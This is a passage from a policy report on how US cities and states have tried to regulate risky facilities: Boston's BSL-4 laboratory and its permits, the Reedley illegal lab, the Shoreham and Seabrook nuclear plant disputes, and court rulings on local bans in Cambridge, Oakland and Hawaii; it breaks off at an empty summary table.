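Neither court stopped construction. In October 2006 the federal judge allowed it to continue while NIH studied the risks again, as Jahnke (2006) reported for the university in *Court ruling says Biosafety lab construction may continue*. The building was 70% complete by the time of the state ruling, according to The Scientist's *Another bump for Boston biolab* (2007). The university took a financial risk, since it could finish the building and still not get permission to use it as planned.

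### Measuring the risk again

NIH published a new draft assessment in 2007, and the state asked the National Research Council to review it. The Council's committee replied on November 29 that the draft was "not sound and credible." NIH had modeled four viruses, including Ebola, that were poor tests of an urban outbreak. Ebola spreads mainly through contact with blood, so it was unlikely to travel widely by the routes NIH had considered. The models also assumed very low transmission and ignored population density, so an outbreak would die out in both the city and the countryside. The committee wanted NIH to include more contagious germs, such as influenza and SARS, even though laboratories handle them at BSL-3. Scientists assign germs to BSL-4 because they are deadly and untreatable, and such germs do not necessarily spread easily.

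The committee expected that the risk to the community might be low at all three sites NIH had compared, but found that the draft did not support that conclusion.

NIH appointed a panel of 16 outside experts and hired a consulting firm to start again. The Council found more flaws in 2010, including the use of expert opinion where data were missing, but later called a nearly finished draft a substantial improvement. The final version, published on July 6, 2012, was 2,700 pages long. Its analysts considered more than 300 possible incidents involving 13 pathogens and compared Boston with a suburban site in Tyngsborough, Massachusetts, and a rural one in Peterborough, New Hampshire.

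They estimated that an earthquake strong enough to destroy the building would infect a member of the public with Rift Valley fever, the likeliest of the 13 pathogens, about once in 100,000 years. A more ordinary route was a laboratory worker who unknowingly became infected and passed the pathogen on. For the 1918 influenza virus, the worst case, they expected this to infect someone outside the laboratory once in 550 to 16,000 years. The risks were higher in Boston than at the suburban and rural sites, but only slightly, partly because so many people commute to and from those towns.

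These figures are less precise than they look. The evidence on BSL-4 infections came from five facilities that had recorded no infections in 700,000 hours of work, and a panel of experts made estimates where the published studies lacked data. The analysts did not estimate the probability of terrorism or sabotage.

NIH approved the assessment in January 2013, and the state gave its environmental approval in March. Saris ruled for NIH on September 30, 2013, ten years after the award. In May 2014 a state judge dismissed the last lawsuit. On the same day the city council voted 8-5 against banning BSL-4 research in Boston, as BU Today's *NEIDL Takes Two Steps toward Full Operation* reported.

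### Where the delay came from

The university had planned to open the laboratory in the fall of 2008, and builders finished it that September. BSL-4 work started nearly ten years later.

| Period | Length | What the university was waiting for |
|---|---|---|
| September 2008 to January 2013 | 4 years 4 months | The new federal risk assessment, which NIH undertook because of the lawsuits |
| January 2013 to May 2014 | 1 year 4 months | State environmental approval and the last court rulings |
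| May 2014 to December 2016 | 2 years 7 months | City and federal reviews of BSL-4 work, running at the same time |
| December 2016 to December 2017 | 1 year | The city's permit alone |
| December 2017 to August 2018 | 8 months | The first shipment of BSL-4 germs, after all approvals |

The lawsuits and the reviews they forced therefore account for more than five and a half years of the delay. The city was the only remaining obstacle for one year. For another two and a half years, it shared responsibility with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal agency that licenses work with the most dangerous germs.

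It is hard to determine how much of that middle period was due to the city. Its health agency, the Boston Public Health Commission, began reviewing the application before the last lawsuit ended. An advisory committee reviewed all 18 documents over eleven meetings, and by March 2015 the Commission's staff considered the university ready for a permit once it met several conditions, according to Farland (2015), in *NEIDL Biosafety Level 4 Permit Application*. One condition was CDC approval, which came only in December 2016. Another was a place to isolate an exposed worker, and the hospital unit for this needed renovation and trained staff. In *Permitting Process of Biosafety Level 4 Facility*, two of the city's regulators, Muchohi and Farland (2018), also attributed the delay to lawsuits, media requests, proposals for a council ban, and changes in the laboratory's staff and procedures while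 the application was pending.

The delay produced some safety improvements. NIH's threat assessment recommended extra security measures, and in 2013, before she ruled, Saris asked for evidence that the university was adopting them. But the delay also meant that a finished laboratory designed to study Ebola could not handle the virus at any point during the largest Ebola epidemic on record, in West Africa.

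### How the city's permit works

The Commission adopted its rules for high-containment laboratories in September 2006, while the lawsuits were under way. Like Cambridge, it relied on existing public health powers. According to *Boston to regulate research* (Miller, 2006), federal rules then covered certain listed germs but set no general biosafety requirements for laboratories.

The Boston Public Health Commission's *Biological Laboratory Regulations* (2019) go further than most local rules because they cover individual research projects as well as buildings. Every laboratory that works at BSL-3 or BSL-4, or uses recombinant DNA at BSL-2 or above, needs a permit, which it must renew each year. A laboratory must also notify the Commission at least 30 days before starting a new BSL-3 or BSL-4 project. The Commission's executive director must approve each one, and BSL-4 projects first go to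 the Boston Biosafety Committee, the advisory group that reviewed NEIDL's application. In 2018, five of the committee's 11 members were community representatives.

Inspectors can arrive without notice and read any document about the laboratory's operations. The Commission can fine a laboratory $1,000 a day for each violation and close it immediately if a violation threatens public health. Laboratories must give workers an anonymous way to report safety problems and may not retaliate against them.

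The rules also ban classified research on dangerous germs, which spared the city from supervising work it could not fully examine. The ban covers any secrecy condition, including one in a private contract, that would keep the Commission from knowing everything about the work. A laboratory that withholds information on those grounds loses its permit and must close.

Boston had long prohibited recombinant DNA work at BSL-4, much as Cambridge had. In 2018, the year BSL-4 work began, the university asked to make Ebola and Marburg viruses that produce fluorescent proteins, using a technique that the CDC had recommended. The advisory committee supported the project and proposed replacing the ban with case-by-case review, according to Muchohi, McAdam and McCann (2018), in *Boston Biosafety Update*. The Commission lifted the ban in 2019. The ban had been easy to keep while no one in the city could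 do the work, but once a laboratory made a specific and apparently reasonable request, the city preferred to use its judgment.

### The coronavirus experiment of 2022

In October 2022 NEIDL scientists posted a paper on why the omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus caused milder disease than earlier variants. They had put omicron's spike protein, the part that attaches to cells, on an older strain. In a BSL-3 laboratory the hybrid killed 80% of infected mice, while omicron itself killed none (Gillum and Vogel, 2022). A British newspaper reported that the scientists had created a deadly new strain. The university called the coverage false and said the hybrid was less dangerous than the older strain, which it considered the more relevant comparison.

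The federal institute that funded some of the laboratory's work had not known about the hybrid. The paper cited five NIH grants, but Waters (2022), the university's head of research, told NIH that three were cited by mistake and the other two had paid only for shared equipment. She wrote that the experiment was university-funded and outside the scope of the research grants. If she was right, NIH's grant conditions did not apply to the experiment, although the city's permit did.

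The Commission and the university's own safety committee had approved the research in March 2020. In November 2022 the Commission's executive director, Bisola Ojikutu, told the Boston Board of Health that the work appeared to match those approvals and comply with safety requirements, according to the board's *Minutes of the Board of Health* (2022). She had also asked outside consultants how the Commission could improve its review of applications.

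Scientists first identified omicron in November 2021, about 20 months after the approval, so the Commission cannot have considered this particular hybrid in its 2020 review and must have approved a broader program of coronavirus research. The rules require notice of a new "project or program," which leaves a laboratory some room to decide when an experiment is new enough to report. A city that reviews projects by title and general plan can therefore miss an experiment that later alarms people.

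Alina Chan, a biologist who lives in Boston, questioned in comments to CBS News whether a relatively small group should be able to approve the riskiest experiments in a major city without telling the public in advance. Boston's rules require laboratories to hold at least one open safety committee meeting a year, but these meetings do not necessarily give the public advance notice of each risky experiment.

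### Davis opposed its laboratory before the award

The University of California, Davis, entered the same federal competition as Boston University, proposing a $200 million complex on the edge of its campus. The plan divided the town in early 2003. On February 5 the city council rejected a motion to oppose the project, 3-2, and instead voted 4-1 to ask the university for more information. Mayor Susie Boyd later drafted a letter of opposition, arguing that more information was unlikely to reduce the concern or division, according to UC Davis' *Council considers letter opposing lab*. A city commission voted 6-1 to advise the council to oppose the laboratory, but the supervisors of neighboring Sacramento County unanimously endorsed it.

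Residents worried about accidents, security and possible secret weapons research. Ecology Center's *When It’s Ebola, NIMBY Makes Sense* noted that a monkey's escape from the university's primate center in February hurt the university's case.

The city could not veto the project because local zoning does not bind the university, a state institution. Opponents therefore appealed to the decision-makers. Boyd wrote to the university, and Senator Barbara Boxer wrote to the director of the federal institute that would choose the winner, according to Daily Nexus' *UC Briefs* (2003). In response, the university agreed to consider other locations and invited other local governments to offer them by May 15, 2003. In September the institute gave its awards to Boston and to the University of Texas Medical Branch in Galveston.

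The opposition may have hurt the Davis bid, but the competition had only two winners, and the university might have lost anyway. Boston won despite a divided neighborhood. Davis had better timing, because its council objected while the federal institute could still easily choose another bidder. Boston's residents went to court after the money had been awarded and had to fight a project that was already being built. The quick result in Davis also meant that no one ever produced a full public assessment of the risks there.

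### Reedley found a laboratory by accident

Reedley is a city of about 25,000 people in California's Central Valley. In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, its code enforcement officer, noticed a garden hose coming out of the wall of a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. Inside she found people in laboratory coats, thousands of containers of biological samples and chemicals, and about 1,000 mice. The company using the warehouse, which made medical test kits, had no license to operate in the city.

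Some labels named HIV and the germs that cause malaria and COVID-19. City and county officials obtained court orders, had the mice put down and cleared the building during 2023. A US House committee that investigated the case reported in November 2023 that the CDC had refused to test the samples. The CDC said it had found no sign of the germs that federal law requires laboratories to register. A private laboratory with neither those germs nor federal research money had no general duty to tell a federal biosafety regulator that it existed.

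In October 2023, prosecutors charged the operator, Jia Bei Zhu, with selling misbranded test kits and lying to the Food and Drug Administration. They did not charge him over how he stored germs. In early 2026, police and federal agents searched a Las Vegas house that they linked to him and took samples for testing.

Harper succeeded because she had authority to enter the building over an ordinary code violation, which required no knowledge of biology. A permit system like Boston's might not have helped, since it depends on laboratories applying, and an operator who ignores business license rules would probably ignore permit rules too. But her discovery also depended on luck, because a careful operator would not have left a hose in the wall.

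### What local officials could not judge

Boston's advisory committee was most useful on questions an informed outsider can check, such as whether staff had trained on their procedures and whether a hospital could isolate an exposed worker. The committee recognized that it lacked BSL-4 experience and recommended hiring a consultant who had it. The Commission hired one in 2016.

The committee could not have worked out on its own how likely a germ was to escape and spread. National experts needed several years and three attempts to do it, and they still relied partly on informed guesses. Residents could not check all of the result, because the assessment of sabotage and terrorism was kept secret, even from the plaintiffs. Its analysts ranked laboratory workers as a greater threat than outsiders. Residents got better analysis by persuading judges that the first report was incomplete, which was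 much easier to prove than that the laboratory was unsafe.

Deciding whether an experiment is worth its risk is even harder, and Boston's rules give officials little guidance. They forbid research that could make a dangerous germ more harmful only if the work has no peaceful purpose. The omicron experiment clearly had a peaceful purpose. When it became controversial, the Commission could ask whether the laboratory had followed its approved procedures, but had no agreed standard for deciding whether the scientists should have made the virus.

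## Could local governments stop nuclear power plants?

American cities and counties have almost no say over the safety of nuclear power plants, because federal law reserves that question for a federal agency. But Suffolk County, New York, helped keep a finished plant from opening by refusing to plan for an accident at the Shoreham reactor on Long Island. In 1989 the state made a deal to close the plant, which had not yet sold any electricity. The same tactic failed at Seabrook, New Hampshire, where a reactor opened even though neighboring Massachusetts refused to plan for an accident.

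### Why radiation safety is a federal matter

The federal government had a monopoly on nuclear technology until 1954, when Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act to let private companies own reactors. Each company needed a license from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), whose regulatory work passed to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in the 1970s. Nothing in the Act expressly stopped states or cities from regulating radiation, so courts had to work out what Congress intended.

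They relied heavily on a 1959 amendment. It let the AEC hand control of some radioactive materials to a state, by agreement with the governor, but required the AEC to keep control of reactors. It also left state and local agencies free to regulate for purposes "other than protection against radiation hazards."

In May 1969, Minnesota's pollution agency issued a permit for the Monticello nuclear plant, on the Mississippi River, with much stricter limits on radioactive discharges than those of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The owner could have obeyed both sets of limits, but it sued. In *Northern States Power Company v. the State of Minnesota* (1971), the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit held that federal law preempted the field, so only the AEC could set such limits. The judges reasoned that if states already had authority over radiation, Congress would not have needed to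 let the AEC share it by agreement. The Supreme Court affirmed the decision in 1972 without writing an opinion.

Courts apply the same test to local ordinances, according to *State Authority to Regulate Nuclear Power* (Heflin 2023), a report for the US Congress. *Preemption Under the Atomic Energy Act*, an article in the *Environmental Law Reporter*, describes how a federal court voided a New York City nuclear law on these grounds. In 1965 an appeals court allowed a municipality to ban power lines that the AEC needed for its own work, and Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act that year to override the ruling.

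### Economic reasons, but not safety

States did keep one way to stop a plant. In 1976 California halted new nuclear plants until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a proven method of permanently disposing of high-level waste. Utilities sued, and on April 20, 1983, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law. Justice Byron White's opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pacific Gas & Elec. v. Energy Resources Comm'n* set out what a state could and could not do:

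| State action | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| Regulate how a company builds or runs a reactor, for any reason | No |
| Halt new plants because they are unsafe | No |
| Halt new plants because they are a poor investment or the state does not need the power | Yes |
| Decide land use, electricity rates and which types of power plant to license | Yes |

California said its reasons were economic. Without a disposal site, waste would pile up at the reactors, and utilities might face unpredictable costs or have to shut down. The utilities suspected that the real motive was safety, because the legislature had written the law as an alternative to Proposition 15, a ballot measure that would have imposed a similar ban to protect people and land from harm. Voters rejected the measure in June 1976.

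The Court declined to look for the legislature's true motive. White wrote that legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons, and that a state could stop every plant anyway by refusing to certify, on economic grounds, that it was needed. Justices Harry Blackmun and John Paul Stevens agreed with the result but thought a state should also be able to ban new plants for safety reasons.

The legal scholar Tarlock objected in *California Need Not Go Nuclear* (1983) that a law's validity now depended on how legislators had drafted it. A state that feared radiation could justify its law by citing costs instead. Courts later made this harder. In 2004 an appeals court struck down several Utah laws, including one that required counties to address nuclear waste in their land use plans, because the state had not shown any purpose besides safety. In 2013 another appeals court struck down two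 Vermont laws that required the legislature's permission for the Vermont Yankee plant to keep running. The judges found from the legislative record that lawmakers had worried mainly about radiation and had tried to hide that concern.

The Supreme Court has since made the role of motive less certain. In 2019 it let Virginia keep its ban on uranium mining, but no opinion won a majority. Three justices said the ban stood because the Act does not regulate mining, and they doubted that courts should examine a legislature's motives at all. California's moratorium is still in force, according to Heflin.

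The 1983 ruling helped counties much less than states, because states, not counties, set electricity rates and decide whether a utility needs another plant. Zoning was also of little use to Suffolk County, because Shoreham was nearly finished.

### Suffolk County refuses to plan

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) announced plans for a nuclear plant in Suffolk County in 1965. LILCO expected to open the plant, called Shoreham, by 1973 at a cost of $65 million to $75 million, according to a reader's letter in Newsday. The county at first supported the project and helped with emergency plans, according to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission decision.

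In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had a serious accident. Federal regulators had paid little attention to emergency planning because they expected good engineering to make it unnecessary. In August 1980, the NRC adopted a rule that it would license a plant only if the agency had "reasonable assurance" that adequate measures could and would protect the public in an emergency. It also set 16 standards for state and local emergency plans. For the first time, a federal license depended on work that local governments normally did, such as directing an evacuation.

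Suffolk County reconsidered its support in early 1982. It returned $150,000 that LILCO had paid toward an emergency plan, to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. The county then spent about $600,000 of its own money on outside experts, who delivered a draft plan in December. Legislators held eight days of hearings and visited Three Mile Island.

On February 17, 1983, Suffolk County legislators voted 15-1 to reject the draft emergency plan, along with a plan LILCO had submitted to the state. Their resolution declared that no plan could protect residents from a serious accident at Shoreham and ended the county's planning. Long Island is narrow, and people living east of the plant would have had to drive toward it to leave by road. Six days later, Suffolk County (1983) asked the NRC to end the licensing case. The county argued that federal rules required a workable local plan and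 that, since it would not adopt one, the NRC had no basis for granting a license.

The county had done serious work before reaching this conclusion, but it also wanted to stop the plant. The resolution directed the county executive, Peter Cohalan, to make sure state and federal decisions were consistent with the county's, and Cohalan said that Shoreham should never operate.

### Refusing to help and getting in the way

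In April 1983, the NRC's licensing board denied the county's motion to end the case. The agency decided that it had to consider a plan written by the utility if state and local governments offered none. LILCO filed one on May 26, according to Malsch's *Disposition of Suffolk County "Motion for Commission Ruling on LILCO's 'Utility Plan'"* (1983). New York State sided with the county. In 1985 the licensing board rejected LILCO's application because the county's refusal had made the company's plan inadequate.

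LILCO's supporters sued Suffolk County, and the company joined them, arguing that the Atomic Energy Act preempted the county's resolutions. The Second Circuit ruled against them in *Citizens for an Orderly Energy Policy, Inc. v. County of Suffolk* (1987), noting that LILCO could still apply for a license and that only the NRC could deny it. "Suffolk simply has refused to cooperate," the judges wrote. LILCO could sue over any improper act of obstruction, but the county's resolutions were not such an act.

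By then the county had also passed a law making it a crime to play the part of local officials in a drill of LILCO's plan, which the federal government had scheduled for February 13, 1986. John Roberts, then a White House lawyer and now chief justice, described the dispute in a memo, *Shoreham Nuclear Plant* (Roberts, 1986). The federal government joined LILCO in suing over the law.

### The regulator changes its rule

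In July 1986 the NRC's commissioners overruled their licensing board. They told it to assume that, in a real accident, county officials would do their best to protect residents and would use LILCO's plan because it was better than nothing. The NRC called this the "realism doctrine."

The commissioners then made the doctrine a general rule, effective December 1987. Under it, the NRC judges a utility's plan by the same standards as a government's, with allowances for steps the utility cannot take alone. The agency may presume that officials would generally follow the utility's plan in an accident. A county can rebut this presumption by offering an adequate plan of its own that it would actually follow. Suffolk County could not easily do that, because a good county plan would have met the licensing requirement and contradicted its claim that no plan could work.

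The proposal drew about 11,500 individual letters and 27,000 form letters. In August 1987 the House of Representatives rejected, 261-160, a measure to stop the NRC from applying the rule to Shoreham and Seabrook. Massachusetts, New York and Suffolk County then challenged the rule in court and lost at the First Circuit in *Commonwealth of Massachusetts v. United States of America* (1988). The judges noted that Congress had allowed for a "State, local, or utility plan" in 1980. They also found it reasonable to expect that officials who had refused to plan would still help in an accident.

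That expectation is plausible, but the response might still be inadequate. Officials who had never trained with a plan would probably carry it out badly. In explaining the rule, the NRC (1988) conceded that a utility's plan was unlikely to protect people as well as one with full local participation. It also acknowledged that a local refusal could still block a plant indirectly if the utility's plan proved inadequate. The county's tactic therefore carried a risk for its own residents, who would have lived near a reactor with a weaker emergency plan if Shoreham had opened without the county's cooperation.

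### The deal that closed Shoreham

In early 1989 LILCO agreed to transfer the Shoreham plant to a New York State agency for one dollar. About six weeks later, in April, the NRC granted the full-power license that the county had opposed for six years. Richard Kessel, who later led the Long Island Power Authority, told the Long Island Press that the plant would have operated commercially if the state had not made the deal.

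LILCO had spent more than $5 billion and 22 years on the reactor. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #74* gives an estimated decommissioning cost of nearly $1 billion, for a total of about $6 billion. Long Islanders paid much of this through their electricity bills.

The county was not responsible for most of the overrun. Shoreham was already ten years behind its original schedule when the legislators voted in 1983, and according to the letter in Newsday, LILCO was at fault for enlarging the plant and pursuing three others that it never built. But every further year of delay was costly for LILCO, which had billions of dollars tied up in an idle reactor.

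The Union of Concerned Scientists attributes the closure largely to local concerns about emergency planning. That explanation is fair if it includes the state's role. New York supported the county's refusal and also regulated LILCO's rates, so the company had strong reasons to bargain with the state. LILCO had also become unpopular after a 1985 storm left parts of eastern Long Island without power for up to two weeks. The county's refusal delayed the plant, and the state used its economic power to close it.

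Only the NRC could deny the license, but its rules made the license depend on a plan that needed local help, and no one could force the county to provide it. LILCO therefore had to persuade the NRC to accept a substitute, which took until 1989. Another local government could copy the county's approach only if a higher government required a license and made local cooperation a condition of it.

Timing also mattered. The NRC can license a plant to run at up to 5% of full power without reviewing off-site emergency plans. If a fully operating plant's emergency plan has serious flaws, the owner has four months to correct them before the NRC must decide whether to shut the plant down. A county that withdraws its help from an operating reactor is therefore in a much weaker position than Suffolk County was.

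### Seabrook opened anyway

The Seabrook plant is on the New Hampshire coast, and six Massachusetts towns lie within its 10-mile emergency zone. Massachusetts Governor Michael Dukakis refused to submit emergency plans for the towns, arguing that people could not evacuate safely in summer, when beach traffic filled the area's narrow roads. After the NRC changed its rule, the plant's chief owner wrote the plans itself, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Seabrook Evacuation Plans Tentatively Approved*.

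Amesbury, Salisbury, Newbury and West Newbury joined Massachusetts in contesting Seabrook's license, as did Hampton, New Hampshire. They challenged the owner's plan and the results of a June 1988 drill. The NRC authorized a full-power license on November 9, 1989, and the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Intervenors' Supplemental Motion and Memorandum* (1989) asked the agency to revoke the decision. Massachusetts argued that the NRC had to judge a plan by the radiation dose people would actually receive. The D.C. Circuit upheld the full-power license in *Massachusetts v. NRC* (1991), although it found that the NRC had not properly explained one step in granting an earlier low-power testing license. Seabrook began selling electricity in 1990.

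The two cases differed mainly in which state refused. New York regulated LILCO and could offer it a settlement. Massachusetts had no such power over Seabrook, which was in New Hampshire, and the plant's owner needed to replace only the Massachusetts part of the emergency plan. Massachusetts could delay the plant but had little to bargain with.

Seabrook also showed how easily a regulator can remove this kind of leverage. In 1988 the NRC revised its requirements for low-power tests after a dispute over whether Seabrook's public warning system had to be ready before testing (Stello 1988, *Final Rule on Emergency Planning and Preparedness Requirements*).

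### How common was this?

Shoreham was an exception. When the NRC changed its rule in 1987, only Shoreham and Seabrook had license applications pending without full state or local cooperation. Some cities declared themselves nuclear-free zones in the 1980s, but mostly to keep out weapons work.

Federal protection from local vetoes did not guarantee that companies would build reactors or keep them running. Heflin attributes the industry's long slump partly to construction costs, accidents, politics and a poor economic climate. The owner of Vermont Yankee won its case in 2013 and announced the plant's closure shortly afterward, citing low natural gas prices. The reactor shut down permanently in December 2014.

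## When have courts let a city ban research?

Few American cities have banned a kind of research outright, and fewer have successfully defended a ban in court. In 1985 the highest court in Massachusetts let Cambridge ban work on nerve agents, even though the Department of Defense was paying for the work. Federal courts later struck down Oakland's ban on nuclear weapons work and three Hawaii counties' limits on genetically engineered crops. Cambridge won largely because its rule dealt with a narrow local danger and didn't conflict with federal law.

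### Nerve agents in Cambridge

Arthur D. Little, a private defense contractor, agreed in 1982 and 1983 to test small quantities of chemical weapons for the Department of Defense. Testing began in fall 1983 at its Levins Laboratory, beside a highway and within several hundred feet of homes and shops. The news surprised Cambridge city councilors, who voted unanimously to ban the work until a committee could study the danger, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Nerve-gas testing in Cambridge*.

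On March 13, 1984, Cambridge's health commissioner banned testing, storing, transporting or disposing of five agents in the city: sarin, soman, VX, mustard and lewisite. The commissioner relied on general state public health laws, as the city had for gene splicing. The company sued, and court orders blocked the ban for nearly all of the next 16 months.

A consulting firm analyzed the hazard for the city in June but declined to say whether it was acceptable. In September the city's Scientific Advisory Committee reported that a release was "unlikely but not impossible" and that the benefits of the research did not justify a lethal risk to the public. The Harvard Crimson's *Scientists Ponder Gas Disaster* (1984) described the committee's worst case, in which a fire sent half a liter of nerve agent through a broken window and past a motel, a playground and a disco, exposing several hundred people.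 State inspectors, however, found "excellent safety practices" at the laboratory, according to Schmidt's *Nerve Gas Research Complies With Mass*. The commissioner renewed the ban in September.

### Why the ban survived

In *Arthur D. Little, Inc. v. Commissioner of Health and Hospitals of Cambridge* (1985), Arthur D. Little argued that federal law preempted the city's ban, first because the Constitution makes the federal government responsible for national defense. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court answered that a local rule does not fail merely because it has some incidental effect on a defense program. It added that Cambridge was not uniquely suited to the research, which the Department of Defense could do elsewhere. The company also warned that other cities might copy the ban. The court called this hypothetical because only one other city had considered the problem, and noted that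 the Department could always use its own bases.

The company also cited federal statutes on chemical weapons. The court found that most of them bound only the Secretary of Defense and that none promoted private research on these agents. It contrasted them with the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress wrote partly to encourage companies to work with nuclear technology. The company also argued that the ban conflicted with its Defense Department contracts. The justices agreed that it could not obey both, but held that a contract is not federal law, since otherwise the Department could exempt private firms from local health rules by hiring them.

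This reasoning limits what such a ban can achieve. Cambridge won partly because the research could continue somewhere else.

The company's other main argument was that the ban was unreasonable. Under Massachusetts law, it had to prove that no conceivable ground supported the rule. The court would not overrule the commissioner if the need for the ban was "fairly debatable," and the two studies easily met that standard. The court held that the company's promise to keep only a limited quantity at any one time did not matter, because the rule also applied to other laboratories. The rule was general even though Arthur D. Little was the only laboratory doing the banned work, so the company had no right to a hearing before the city adopted it.

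Justice Lynch dissented on whether the ban was reasonable, but not on preemption. He wanted the city to show substantial evidence. The commissioner had imposed the ban before ordering the studies, which looked only at Arthur D. Little and assumed larger quantities than it had promised to use. Neither study estimated how likely an accident was, beyond calling it unlikely. Lynch added that the ban wasted about $1 million that the company had spent on a special laboratory with the city's knowledge and approval. His criticism is persuasive as policy, because the majority's test would uphold almost any health rule meant to prevent a plausible accident, and the city's evidence was much thinner than the risk assessment NIH later produced for Boston's BSL-4 laboratory.

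### Cambridge voters reject a broader ban

Four months before the commissioner acted, on November 8, 1983, Cambridge voters had rejected a ban on nuclear weapons work. The proposal would have allowed two years for converting to other work, then made it a crime to research, develop or produce nuclear weapons or their components in the city. Its main target was Draper Laboratory, which employed about 1,800 people and designed missile guidance systems.

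A poll that Draper commissioned in June found that voters favored the measure two to one. In November they rejected it, 17,331 to 11,667, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Initiative to halt local nuclear-weapons development fails in Cambridge, Mass* (1983). Opponents had raised $540,000, half of it from outside Massachusetts, and supporters about $35,000, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Corporations Helped Halt Nuclear Free Cambridge* (1983). Money was probably not the only reason for the change. The presidents of Harvard and MIT also opposed the measure, and a Draper vice president thought this made voters who supported a nuclear freeze feel less guilty about voting no.

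The two sides also disagreed about free speech. Ernest May, the Harvard historian who led the opposition, said the measure would violate the First Amendment and could outlaw even teaching about arms control. Richard Schreuer, one of the organizers, replied that the measure exempted basic research and restricted only weapons development, according to Physics Today's *Cambridge nixes ban on nuclear-weapons activity*. Because the measure failed, no court had to rule on whether it was constitutional.

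### Oakland's nuclear-free zone

By 1989 more than 160 American communities had declared themselves nuclear-free zones, but most declarations were symbolic. Chicago surveyed more than 300 federal contractors and found none doing nuclear weapons work, according to Nevins's *The Constitutionality of Oakland's Nuclear Free Zone Ordinance*.

Berkeley's stricter law, the *Nuclear Free Berkeley Act* (1986), banned nuclear reactors and all work for nuclear weapons, including secret or classified research, but exempted unclassified research and teaching. Until the work stopped, each facility had to display a sign reading "NUCLEAR WEAPONS WORK CONDUCTED HERE." Violators faced up to 30 days in jail and a $500 fine for each day. The act named the University of California, which ran the Livermore and Los Alamos weapons laboratories, as one of the institutions involved. The city would probably have had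 difficulty enforcing the act against the university, given its immunity from local zoning in Davis.

Oakland went further in November 1988, when 57% of its voters approved Measure T, which banned nuclear weapons work, reactors and the storage of radioactive materials, and regulated shipments through the city. It applied to government agencies as well as companies, and the city housed a Navy supply depot and a federal office that oversaw weapons design at Livermore. In May 1989 Oakland told the federal government it would try to enforce the law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Oakland Set for Showdown With Washington Over Nuclear-Free Zone*. The Justice Department sued that September, in the first federal challenge to any nuclear-free zone.

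Judge John Vukasin announced his decision for the government in April 1990 and issued a written order on August 23. He called the ordinance "so comprehensive, so complete, so all-encompassing" that it had to conflict with federal authority. He held that it violated the Constitution's grant of war powers to the federal government, and that the Atomic Energy Act and a law on transporting hazardous materials preempted parts of it. He left only minor provisions in force, such as posting signs at the city limits.

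Vukasin distinguished Oakland's case from the one Cambridge had won. He described Cambridge's rule as a relatively narrow health and safety measure, whereas Oakland's ordinance expressed general disapproval of nuclear weapons and aimed to change national policy. He acknowledged that the ordinance would interfere little with defense in practice. Two New York courts had reasoned similarly in 1985, when they rejected a proposed city charter amendment that would have kept military nuclear facilities out of New York City. The state's highest court upheld the result on other grounds, so the lower courts' constitutional reasoning did not become precedent.

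Nevins criticizes Vukasin for offering no facts showing that Oakland was regulating nuclear safety, and suggests that a court using the Massachusetts approach could uphold an ordinance as broad as Oakland's. The suggestion seems optimistic, because Cambridge had not tried to control federal agencies, and the Massachusetts court relied on the fact that the military could work elsewhere.

Oakland decided not to appeal. Others tried to, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, turned them away in 1992 because they had never been parties to the case. On June 30 of that year the council replaced the law. The new law exempted the federal and state governments and basic research, and required a permit for private weapons work. The city manager would consider earthquake faults, nearby homes and access for emergency crews, and could grant a permit only if the benefits to residents clearly outweighed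 the risk. This was much closer to a local safety rule, although the council weakened the case for it by also citing "public morality" and the prospect of widespread death from nuclear weapons.

In June 1990 voters in Alameda County, which contains Oakland and the Livermore laboratory, rejected a nuclear-free zone by 145,674 votes to 71,047. Opponents spent more than $600,000 and supporters $55,000, according to the Bulletin of Municipal Foreign Policy.

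### Genetically engineered crops in Hawaii

On November 4, 2014, voters in Maui County banned the growing and testing of genetically engineered plants. Monsanto and a Dow subsidiary farmed thousands of acres there, partly to test new varieties in open fields. The county called the measure a temporary moratorium, but it had no end date. The council could lift it only after a study, a public hearing and a two-thirds vote. Fines started at $10,000 a day and rose to $50,000 for repeat violations.

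The law never took effect. Opponents sued within days, and the county, whose mayor and council had opposed the measure, agreed not to enforce it while the case was pending. In June 2015 Judge Susan Mollway struck it down, emphasizing that she was not ruling on whether engineered crops were beneficial or harmful, according to Civil Beat's *Federal Judge Strikes Down Maui County's GMO Farming Moratorium* (2015). Residents could appeal in the county's place because some of them showed personal harm, such as the risk that engineered crops would contaminate their organic farms.

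In the Ninth Circuit's *Atay v. County of Maui* (2016), Judge Consuelo Callahan upheld Mollway's decision but divided the question in two.

- **Plants under federal control.** The Plant Protection Act expressly forbids states and localities to regulate the movement of plant pests in interstate commerce once the US Department of Agriculture has issued rules on them. The Department treats nearly all engineered plants as pests until it has cleared them, because scientists usually make them with a bacterium on its list of pests. The Act also counts an open field test as movement. It therefore preempted the part of Maui's law that affected research most directly.
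- **Plants the Department had cleared.** Federal law did not protect these from local rules, but Hawaii had its own comprehensive system for regulating harmful plants. The court concluded that this left no room for a county ban.

Maui's voters were mainly worried about cross-pollination and pesticides, which the Department did not treat as plant pest harms. The court held that their motive was irrelevant as long as the law was meant to control the same plants. This was stricter than the rule for nuclear power, under which California could halt new reactors by giving economic reasons. The Act let a county ask the agriculture secretary for an exemption by showing a special need, but Maui had not asked.

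On the same day, the Ninth Circuit struck down two other counties' laws. It held in *Syngenta Seeds, Inc. v. County of Kauai* (2016) that state law preempted Kauai's ordinance regulating pesticides and engineered plants. Hawaii County's partial ban on engineered crops conflicted with state law and, in part, with federal law.

Commentators disagree about what the rulings mean elsewhere. The Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation's *Ninth Circuit Says Hawaii Counties Can't Regulate GM Crops* predicts that local rules will fail and that restrictive state laws probably will too. A law review summary, also titled *Atay v. County of Maui*, interprets the opinion as allowing states and localities to regulate crops that the Department has cleared. The second reading fits the opinion better, but a county can regulate those crops only if state law does not preempt local rules.

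### The tests the courts applied

| Case | Target | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
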